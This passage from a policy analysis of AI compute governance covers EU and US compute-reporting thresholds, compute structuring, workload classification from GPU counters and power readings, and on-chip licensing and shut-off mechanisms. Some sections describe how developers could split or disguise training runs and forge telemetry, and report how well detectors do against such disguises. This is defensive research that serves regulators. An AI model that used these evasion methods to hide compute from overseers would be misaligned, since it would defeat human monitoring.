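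Random noise has to be roughly as large as the usage of the customer it is meant to hide. To hide whether A was a customer at all, the provider would have to add or subtract about 20 million chip-hours, which would make its total of 30 million almost meaningless. Across 20 providers, the errors would typically add up to about 90 million, or 15 per cent of the national total. An observer could also halve the noise by averaging four quarterly reports, if A's usage stayed the same for the year.

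Rounding the reported figures or adding noise to them works fairly well for following national trends but badly for noticing a large training run, because the developer doing the training is also the large customer that these methods are meant to hide.

### Thresholds in current law

The main compute-reporting duty in force today falls on developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses what the Act calls systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

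That notice can come before any training. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the compute before they start their main training run, because they have to plan and reserve the chips in advance. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how the developer reached it. The rounding removes very little information. The margin of error matters more, because the estimate need only be accurate to within 30 per cent, so an honest report of 2.3 × 10²⁵ could mean anything from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵.

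The developer may argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission strongly advises a developer making this argument to support it with details such as the model's architecture, its number of parameters and how the developer processed the training data. A company that wants to escape the Act's heavier duties may therefore have to reveal far more than the notice requires. The Commission also publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

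These notices have been compulsory since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider's records would rarely match the figure in a notice, even if everyone were honest. The developer has to count fine-tuning and the compute it used to generate private synthetic data, including data it threw away, but not safety evaluations or failed experiments. Experiments can take more compute than final training runs, so a company could legally rent several times as much compute as it reports. It might also have done part of the training with another provider. An inspector could ask the company about a mismatch, but the mismatch alone would prove little.

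American state laws also use compute thresholds, but mainly to decide which companies they cover. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, says this total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. On the assumptions above, a developer would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days to reach the threshold. The run on 10,000 chips would therefore require a notice in the EU but would not bring its developer under California's law.

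California requires covered developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report serious incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York will require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists a model's release date, languages and intended uses among a transparency report's contents, but not its training compute. Readers may still be able to infer from such a report that the model used more than 10²⁶ operations.

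New York will also require frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million to file a statement with a new state office. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. It doesn't have to include a compute figure, but the law lets the office require further information, so the office might be able to require one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

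Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has crossed these thresholds. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it has to consider whether someone other than the developer could verify which developers the law covers.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used the figure of 10²⁶ operations, requiring developers to declare training runs above it. That threshold ended when President Trump revoked the order. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which rested partly on the same order, would have required cloud providers to report training runs. This duty depended partly on whether a model could help with malicious cyber activity, but Lu points out that the proposal didn't settle how anyone would determine that.

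All these thresholds become less useful as algorithms improve. Seferis and Fist, who have studied how developers might evade them, cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues add that training compute has become a weaker guide to ability, partly because newer models use more compute to reason when answering questions. They recommend reviewing thresholds regularly and using them to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. The Commission can change the EU's threshold.

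### Splitting a run to avoid a report

A threshold also gives a secretive developer a reason to stay just below it, or to appear to. Splitting or disguising a large job to escape a reporting rule is called compute structuring. The name comes from banking, where people break up large transactions to avoid reports meant to catch money laundering. A developer might divide its training over time, spread it across several accounts or providers, or make it look like another kind of work. If providers had to report only runs above 10²⁶ operations, a developer could split a larger run among several providers so that none of them would have to report it.

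Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that regulators could probably catch this. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
- Those providers can record basic facts about each job, such as the hardware, duration and network traffic, without reading code or data.
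- They know who their customers are.
- They can share information about large jobs with one another or with a central regulator.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes much longer will be out of date.

The method first picks out jobs that might be training. It then adds up the compute of jobs from the same customer that follow one another, or that run at the same time and exchange large amounts of data. If the combined amount or speed is above a set limit, the customer is due for an inspection.

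Detecting a training run split across accounts and providers requires three of the five measures at once. Identity checks show which accounts belong to the same developer. Shared reports allow jobs to be added up across providers, and workload classification keeps unrelated computing, such as weather simulations and busy websites, out of the sums. The regulator needs an entry for each large job, so provider totals wouldn't be enough.

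Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could replace customers' legal names with identifiers. That would offer some privacy, but each customer would need the same identifier at every provider for the method to work. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could probably guess which companies many of the identifiers belonged to.

The method would also cover much smaller jobs than the law does, because it has to detect training runs that are split into several jobs. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest looking at individual jobs from 10²⁴. About 320 of the chips in the example could do that much in 90 days, for roughly $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. The method can also flag a job for its speed or network connections alone. Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer training runs, and think this would be tolerable because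 so few companies can afford frontier training. This seems optimistic, because many companies can afford $1.4 million.

Some of the assumptions are also harder to meet than they look. Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to verify their customers' identities, but the United States never finalised its 2024 proposal to require this. They acknowledge that sharing reports across borders would be politically difficult. If a developer trains in its own data centre, no provider reports its compute use unless the rules treat the developer as a provider.

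Seferis and Fist's detection method seems plausible but unproven. They tested it only by reasoning through the ways a developer might try to evade it, and didn't run it on a provider's records or ask anyone to try to beat it. They also point out that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training, so nobody knows how many harmless customers the method would flag.

Seferis and Fist identify one case in which the method would fail. If developers learned to train a frontier model in almost independent pieces that exchanged hardly any data, nothing would link the pieces. Experiments with small models had already cut the data exchanged by a factor of about 500. They think that even a thousandfold cut would leave enough traffic to detect at the frontier, and it was unclear whether the technique would work on models that large. They suggest that if it did, regulators might need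 hardware that can attest to what it has been doing.

### Scores

The table scores the three kinds of report on the same six scales, from 0 (least intrusive) to 4. The scores are again judgements, and they assume that provider totals and run reports go to a single regulator and that threshold notices follow the EU's rules.

| Scale | Provider totals | Run reports by providers | Threshold notices by developers |
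|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of people covered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Who receives the data | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Power to stop work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New security risk | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Information about quantity would normally score 2 on kind of information, but provider totals score 1 because they describe the provider's business rather than any one customer's. That score should rise to 2 for a provider with one or two dominant customers. Run reports and threshold notices both score 3 because they reveal that an identified company is training a model. The notices score higher on who receives the data because the Commission publishes its list of models.

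Provider totals are no more intrusive than run reports on any scale, and less intrusive on at least one. Their scores add up to 5, compared with 8 for threshold notices, and they remain less intrusive than the notices unless the number of people covered is given more than four times the weight of each other scale.

Aggregate reports would probably be adequate for measuring national capacity and its growth, even if the figures were somewhat rounded. Threshold notices instead tell a regulator about a particular model, sometimes before training starts. They work well for developers that intend to comply, and large fines give others a reason to. But a developer determined to hide a run won't send a notice, so finding the run would depend on whistleblowers or someone else's records.

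Provider totals would rarely fill that gap. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would use about 69 million chip-hours, or 12 per cent of the national total of 600 million in the earlier example. OpenAI's capacity grew nearly tenfold in two years, or by about a third each quarter on average, so an extra 12 per cent could easily look like ordinary growth. The run would be much easier to see in a single provider's total, but the regulator would still have to find out what the chips were used for.

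## Classifying workloads as training, inference or other

A provider's usage total doesn't show whether the chip-hours were used to train a model or to answer chatbot questions. Workload classification means inferring the kind of job from its physical effects, such as moment-to-moment changes in a chip's power draw. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that it works well on honest customers but less reliably on those who disguise their work. It also requires the provider to collect readings from many customers who have done nothing wrong.

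### How training differs from inference

A language model answers a question by passing the text through its layers of calculations, which engineers call a forward pass. Training follows the forward pass with a backward pass, which calculates how much each of the model's weights contributed to the error, and then an optimiser update, which adjusts the weights. A training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

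The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that a developer can shift this energy use or do less training, but can't train the model without it.

High energy use alone doesn't identify training, because the provider doesn't know how much text a job has processed, and a busy chatbot can use a chip just as heavily. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 deliberately difficult settings for work that wasn't training. In 101 of them, the chip did about as many calculations per byte of data moved as it does in training. A classifier therefore has to use patterns over time.

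During training, a chip's power briefly dips at the optimiser update, which mostly moves data in and out of memory and so requires less calculation. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this update was the most recognisable part of training. In large training clusters, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference is less regular, because requests arrive at unpredictable times and the server keeps adding and removing them.

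Classification software divides the readings into windows of, say, 30 seconds and calculates statistics for each one, such as the average power and how regularly it rises and falls. It compares these with labelled examples from known jobs and estimates the probability that each window comes from a training run. Whoever runs the software chooses the probability that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold detects more training runs but causes more false alarms.

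### From billing records to code

The evidence can come from four sources, listed here from the furthest from a customer's content to the closest:

- provider records, such as the chips ordered, the hours used, and the power and network traffic of a whole cluster
- on-chip counters, which measure things like utilisation, memory use and temperature on each chip
- outside power probes, which can take millions of readings a second from a chip's power cable
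- code inspection, in which someone reads the customer's program or data

Providers already collect the first kind of evidence, and Heim and colleagues found that some also collect the second. Providers typically design their services so that they can't keep or inspect customers' code and data. A rule that forced them to read encrypted content would also raise the constitutional problems Lu describes.

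A sensor's distance from the chip is a poor guide to how much it reveals. A probe on the power cable can record far more detail than the chip's own counters. A meter on the building's power supply usually records much less detail than either, because it takes only a few readings a second and measures the combined power of thousands of chips.

Ansari cites an earlier result of 95 per cent accuracy in identifying AI training across ten model designs, based on cluster records and readings from individual machines. Ansari considers this kind of classification ready to use in cooperative clouds, but not yet against customers who try to evade it.

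Monitoring the public electricity grid can also supply some evidence. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a hidden group of 16 H100 chips would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, including cooling, which is as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use much less power when they are closed. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a comparably steady load. A steady load could help inspectors find an undeclared site, but they would still have to visit it to learn what was using the power.

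### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the host computer. Taking these readings once a second doesn't measurably slow the job. A more detailed profiling tool that other researchers used added at least 1,200 per cent to the running time.

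They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were something else, such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency. Their software first separates AI jobs from other jobs, then training from inference. The second step uses changes in power and memory use over time rather than their absolute levels, which vary between chips.

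On runs held back for testing, the software classified 98.2 per cent of the 30-second windows correctly. It flagged 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others (its false-positive rate). When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the examples and tested the software on that model, accuracy was at least 99 per cent.

The results for disguised training were more mixed. Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as something else, using 20 families of disguise. They tested each family on a classifier whose training data included examples of the other families but not of that one. The detection rate was below 90 per cent for five of the 20. The lowest rate was 43 per cent, for a disguise from a round in which the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier. The next lowest was 59 per cent.

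When the disguised training ran on several GPUs at once, the software detected at least 99.6 per cent of it. This is encouraging because frontier training always needs many chips. But the largest test used eight GPUs in a single server, and a frontier run may use tens of thousands. The experiments also left out some types of work that are common in a real cloud, including inference for many users at once and large-scale data processing. The software's false-positive rate there could be quite different from 3.06 per cent.

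### Who controls the readings

A cloud customer usually can't alter the counters' readings, because the provider controls the machine that collects them. But a company that trains models in its own data centre controls both the job and the software that reports on it. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of the host computer can forge or suppress the readings, even on high-end chips like the H100. Improving the classifier wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still be working from false readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results depend on trustworthy counters, which for such a company would require tamper-resistant hardware.

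Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 instead of using the chip's counters. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, at about 10 million readings a second, covering 17 AI models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models it had not seen.

They also made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. They tested software on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, and between 48 and 88 per cent under the fourth. A separate rule that checked only for the dip from the optimiser update raised the detection rate for the fourth disguise to at least 98 per cent.

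These results come from one chip, and the inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not the generation of answers. Probes would also burden the operator considerably, because the auditor would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. The measure is therefore more intrusive if the auditor doesn't trust the operator's readings, because someone else has to take them.

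A single meter on the site's power supply would be easier to install and guard. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed software to find the roughly once-a-second rhythm of a large training run, even when its speed drifts. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. The software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1 per cent of harmless windows. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of windows, but the software detected 87 per cent of the disguised runs over a full day. In small tests, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model to the same standard.

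However, Kimpson and colleagues simulated all of the power readings. Their model of training uses published measurements, but they built the model of inference themselves and had no real readings to check it against, and the false-alarm rate depends directly on the inference model. Ansari's doubt that power readings alone can identify training may be too pessimistic for readings this frequent, but a real test would need measurements from a working data centre.

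Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid the need for trusted readings by having an outside computer send the chip a puzzle and time the reply. The reply takes longer if the chip is busy with something else. In one version, the chip has to keep a 60-gigabyte block of data in its own memory. If another job pushes the block into the host computer's slower memory, the reply takes at least 350 milliseconds longer.

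This method could help check that a supposedly idle chip is idle, but it doesn't separate training from inference. Monfared and colleagues didn't set formal thresholds or measure error rates. Some of the puzzles also slow the customer's work, and the 60-gigabyte block would fill most of the customer's memory on a standard H100.

### Comparing work with a declaration

All the classifiers above need examples of training workloads. Another approach is to record what permitted work looks like and flag anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 by recording the current it drew for 23.4 hours. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle.

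Software that had learned only from this declared work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows containing hidden training. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 training episodes that Kimpson had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The result is statistically compatible with as many as six false alarms per hour of active inference.

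The method depends on good recordings of permitted work. If the inspector forgets to record one kind, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, so the mistake is obvious. When Kimpson left out the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of idle time. If training contaminates the original recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising extra alarms. Inspectors therefore have to witness the recordings and sometimes run known training to check that the alarm still works. When the software relied on recordings from a single day, it flagged 29 per cent of the same harmless work on other days.

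An alarm in this system means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost all the time when the chip ran ordinary non-AI software that hadn't been declared. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an inquiry but does not by itself prove a violation.

Kimpson also ran two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings. One caught all three of the most closely hidden training runs but labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4 per cent of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the three runs. Both had performed well on their own test data, and Kimpson used the same kind of chip. A provider that bought a ready-made classifier could get similarly poor results without knowing it.

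Checking declarations might suit a data centre that does a few kinds of work under an international agreement. It would suit a public cloud much less, because thousands of customers would have to describe everything they planned to run, and the provider would have to record an example of each workload.

### Why most alarms could be wrong

Suppose a provider scans 10,000 jobs that customers have declared as something other than training, and 100 of them are hidden training runs. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied to whole jobs, the provider would get:

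true alarms = 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303

About three in four of the 402 alarms would be wrong. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, fewer than 3 per cent of alarms were wrong, because more than half of the runs were training. The classifier would perform no worse at the provider, but it would classify 99 harmless jobs for every hidden training run, and any of those harmless jobs could cause a false alarm.

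If all 100 runs used the hardest disguise, and the software detected only 43 of them, about seven in eight alarms would be wrong.

The published rates describe 30-second windows, not whole jobs, so this example is only a rough guide. A one-hour job has 120 windows. If errors were independent, a harmless one-hour job would have about a 98 per cent chance of causing a false alarm if one flagged window were enough, and almost no chance if most windows had to be flagged. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a harmless job that looks like training in one window will probably look like it in the next.

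Using billing records is an easy way to reduce false alarms. Someone looking for large training runs can ignore small orders, as Heim and colleagues recommend. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 jobs are large, and all 100 hidden runs are among them. The software would still raise about 99 true alarms, but only 12 false ones. The provider would also not need to examine the other 9,500 jobs. This works less well against compute structuring, in which a developer splits a large run into smaller jobs.

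Watching for longer also reduces false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute window, a harmless data centre would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues used a test that combines evidence from many windows and raises an alarm only when enough has built up. It gave false alarms on 3 of 2,000 simulated harmless days. If a provider could match that rate, the 9,900 harmless jobs would trigger about 15 false alarms instead of 303.

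That may be hard to achieve outside a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues list ordinary workloads that could have the same steady rhythm as training, including large batches of offline inference and servers that only process prompts. Such a job would keep looking like training however long the software monitored it. Even a chip's power controls can produce a regular signal.

### What a false alarm costs

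Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much a false alarm harms a customer. The harm would depend mostly on what follows the alarm. A short email asking about the job might take an hour to answer. Suspending a customer who rents 1,000 chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would interrupt $48,000 worth of computing a day, and the customer might also miss a deadline or lose users. A report to a regulator could damage a customer's reputation even if an investigation later cleared them.

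A false alarm can also undo much of the privacy that classification is meant to protect. An innocent customer may find it easiest to prove that a job wasn't training by showing the provider the code. If that became the normal response, the 303 customers with false alarms would have their code inspected because their power use looked unusual.

A second, narrower check could prevent many of these inspections by removing false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp have a separate rule that checks for the optimiser update, which inference doesn't produce. They used it to find training that the main classifier had missed. A provider could instead use a similar check to require signs of an optimiser update before it contacts the customer. Nobody appears to have tested this use, and it would miss some real training. Gargiulo and Kulp's rule also caused some false alarms on recordings that they hadn't used to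 set it.

The second check should preferably use a different signal from the first, because jobs that fool one set of counters may also fool another version of the same software. Rahman and Tajdari found a possible second signal by comparing a desktop chip's power counter with a meter at the wall. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work, but 180 to 230 watts with some disguises. The chip's own counters couldn't detect this extra power use.

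If the second check also suggests training, the provider could ask the customer for an explanation before anyone looks at code. An innocent customer may have mislabelled the job or been fine-tuning a small model, which produces many of the same signals as training a large one. Reinforcement learning is harder to label because the model generates answers and then learns from them, so a single job contains both inference and training.

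### What the readings give away

Rahman and Tajdari call their method "privacy-preserving" because it doesn't use the customer's code, weights or data. That is true of the nine counters, which is a large advantage over inspecting code. But information about physical effects can still reveal things a customer would rather keep secret.

Gargiulo and Kulp summarise earlier research in which attackers used physical signals to work out the structure and weights of AI models. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from the pattern of active parts in a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study that worked out a model's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe measures the same kind of field, so an auditor's recordings could be very useful to a thief.

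Some kinds of telemetry are riskier than others. A counter read once a second combines a huge number of calculations, and none of these studies shows that anyone could recover a user's text from it. But the counters do show when a job starts and stops, how much memory it uses and how heavily it uses the chips. A competitor could learn from them that a developer had begun a large run, or that the run kept failing. Heim and colleagues also warn that collecting some kinds of metadata from individual machines could expose details of a customer's data.

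A regulator could reduce the risk by recording less detail. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate from roughly 10 million to 38,000 readings a second, their accuracy fell only from about 97 to 95 per cent. If the slower rate is accurate enough, there's no good reason to use the faster one. However, Gargiulo and Kulp did not test whether the slower rate hides a model's structure.

The provider could also delete the readings once the customer has had time to dispute an alarm, and keep only the label. Otherwise, someone could later search the readings for something else. For example, Parshall describes how Sacramento's public utility used meter readings collected for billing to pick out customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and gave the lists to the police.

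### Scores

The table scores five versions of workload classification from 0 (least intrusive) to 4. The scores are judgements, and they assume that the provider keeps its records and counter readings and sends the regulator only the alarms that remain after a second check. For probes and code inspection, the regulator collects the evidence itself. In every version, an alarm leads to an inquiry and doesn't automatically stop the job.

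| Scale | Provider records, large jobs | On-chip counters, large jobs | On-chip counters, every job | Outside probes, every job | Code inspection, large jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Number of people covered | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Who receives the data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Power to stop work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
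| New security risk | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first four versions score 3 for the kind of information because they reveal what every scanned customer is doing, even those who never trigger an alarm. Probes would score 4 if their recordings were detailed enough to reveal a model's structure.

Using provider records for large jobs is the least intrusive version, with a total of 6. It scores no higher than the other four on any scale, but it may not be accurate enough on its own. Adding on-chip counters for large jobs raises the total to 8, compared with 11 for reading the counters on every job. Code inspection totals 14 and is more intrusive than reading the counters on every job, unless the number of people covered is weighted more than twice as heavily as each of the other scales.

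Counters on large jobs look like the most promising version for finding a large training run in a cooperative provider's cloud. They can distinguish a training run from a chatbot service on the same 10,000 chips, which a registry or an identity check cannot do. The eight-GPU tests are too small to show that the counters would be adequate at that scale, so a provider would first need to try them on its own customers' work and publish the number of false alarms. If a company runs its own data centre and may be hiding something, the counters would not be adequate without protected hardware, and the regulator would need outside meters or probes.

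## Limits and shut-offs built into chips

A company that runs its own data centre can forge the readings that workload classification depends on. Chips could make forgery much harder by signing their readings with a key that the owner can't extract. But similar circuitry could slow the chips or stop them working, which would give whoever controlled it power over every machine that contained it. On-chip measures therefore vary widely in how intrusive they are.

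### Six functions

Some on-chip functions only produce information, while others interfere with the owner's work. Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 hardware mechanisms covers both kinds and rates how ready each mechanism is. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a working system or prototype exists, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if it is only a concept.

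| Function | Effect on the owner's work | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a fact | None | Near-term with existing commercial features; requires R&D to resist a hostile state |
| Meter use | None | Requires R&D |
| Require a renewable licence | Stops or slows when the licence runs out | Requires R&D |
| Limit connections between chips | Prevents large clusters | Speculative |
| Slow the chip remotely | Takes longer | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
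| Disable the chip | Stops | Requires R&D |

Many of these ideas go back to two reports from January 2024, one by CNAS and one by the research organisation RAND. Under RAND's licensing scheme, as Ansari describes it, an unlicensed chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then do the work of 100, and a 90-day training run would take almost 25 years. The principle has a precedent in Intel's processors, some of which have features that customers pay to unlock.

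### How a chip proves a fact

Remote attestation lets an outsider check a fact about a chip without trusting its owner. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a version that measures how much computing a chip has done:

1. A security module in the chip creates a private key, which stays inside, and a matching public key, which goes to the verifier.
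2. Meters on the chip take a measurement, such as the number of clock cycles it has run.
3. The chip signs the measurement with the private key.
4. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the measurement came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since.

If the verifier's server fails, the chip keeps working and the proof arrives late. But someone who tampers with the meter itself will get a valid signature on a false figure.

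Nvidia's H100 already has some of the features this requires, including a key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. Confidential computing uses these features to prove to a customer that the job is shielded from the provider. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two companies' attempts to use them to produce a signed record of how someone trained a model. In 2025, Nvidia's version couldn't yet cover a job spread over many servers, as frontier training runs are. An owner could also run other software that kept no record, so this approach can support verification but not enforcement.

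### Answering yes or no

A more ambitious design would let a regulator get an answer from a chip without seeing the details. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", that would have access to everything passing in or out. They call the combination a flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work.

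To measure a training run, each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to its chip's results, showing how much computation produced them. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 1.2 × 10²⁵, 0.9 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model. The processors would calculate the total, 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the regulator would receive only a signed statement that it was below 10²⁶.

Receipts could also help show that a company had not trained a large model in secret. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If receipts for harmless jobs and idle time cover 20 million of them, the other 1.6 million could supply about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, which is too little for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The calculation covers only chips the regulator knows about, so the regulator would still need a registry.

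The regulator's question has to be precise enough for a processor to compute the answer. A chip can count operations, but it can't determine whether someone looking for flaws in software plans to repair or exploit them. "Is this model safe?" is also too vague. For questions like these, the regulator's staff might have to read the detailed receipts, which would remove much of the privacy advantage.

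David Dalrymple, one of the report's four authors, originally imagined FlexHEGs as chips that would enforce agreed rules by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first, because nobody could justify trusting such hardware before it had been widely used. Inspectors would have to visit occasionally, and they would need a list of owners and locations.

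### How a licence works

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simple version that a manufacturer could install through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file with the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. A regulator signs the file with a private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key. The chip then goes through four steps:

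1. At start-up, it looks for a licence that has its own ID, a valid signature and a higher number than any licence it has used before.
2. If it finds none, it requests one and does no calculations in the meantime.
3. If it finds one, it records the number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

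Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can email the chip's ID to the regulator and load the licence by hand. The regulator learns which chips the owner has, and could also ask where they are and what they are used for.

A stop signal would disturb honest owners less than licensing, since their chips would keep working by default. But a dishonest owner could block the signal by unplugging a cable. Licensing avoids this problem because a chip that receives no new license eventually stops working.

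The chip has to record used licences in memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie thought existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life would need licences that lasted at least 18 days on average. A regulator who wanted to stop a dangerous project might have to wait that long.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed a more secure version for future chips. Thousands of small circuits would each control something essential, such as addition or the routing of data. Each circuit would generate a random number, and the regulator would sign a licence that worked only with that number. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip around them. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5 per cent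 of the transistors in a chip like the H100. Ansari doubts that circuits this small could also include good defences against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

### When licences stop arriving

Either design halts a chip when its licences run out, whether the regulator has refused to renew them or its server has crashed. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, and that owners could receive new ones by satellite or on storage devices in an emergency. Longer licences give engineers more time to repair a fault but also delay a deliberate shut-off by the same amount.

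One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 circuits each, and two licences per circuit per day. The licensing service would then have to issue 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second. The allowance in each circuit also resets to zero when the chip loses power. After a power cut, a data centre couldn't resume work until it had reached the regulator and received new licences for every chip.

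O'Gara and colleagues point out that even rare faults matter in a large cluster. If each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of halting by mistake on any given day, a training run on 10,000 chips would have about nine such halts in 90 days. Each one could interrupt the whole run, because the chips regularly wait for one another's results.

A flexHEG could respond to tampering by blowing microscopic fuses that destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, but a faulty sensor might still set it off and permanently ruin an honest owner's chip.

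### Who holds the keys

The regulator would keep the private key that signs licences. If someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop for good once their allowances ran out, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places. Someone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the measure but wouldn't stop anyone's chips.

Petrie would not let chip manufacturers decide who gets a licence, because refusing one could bring them bad publicity. In the firmware version, however, the manufacturer still holds the key that signs the firmware, so it could change or remove the rules.

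Several governments could share the power to license. If a licence needs signatures from k out of n governments, any k of them can unlock a chip, and any n − k + 1 can block it by refusing to sign. With five governments, the options include:

| Signatures needed | Governments needed to unlock a chip | Governments needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Stricter conditions for unlocking a chip always make it easier to block. To prevent abuse, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests accepting a licence from any one of five major states. If all five had to sign, any one government could block everyone's chips by refusing, and a broken server in one country would have the same effect.

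### Limits on connections

A connection limit would let individual chips run at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the manufacturer assembles a fixed group of chips, called a pod, that can exchange data quickly only with one another. In the other, each chip has a cap on how many others it can connect to, and a regulator can raise or lower the cap. The fixed version needs no reports or licences, but it makes replacing a broken chip difficult.

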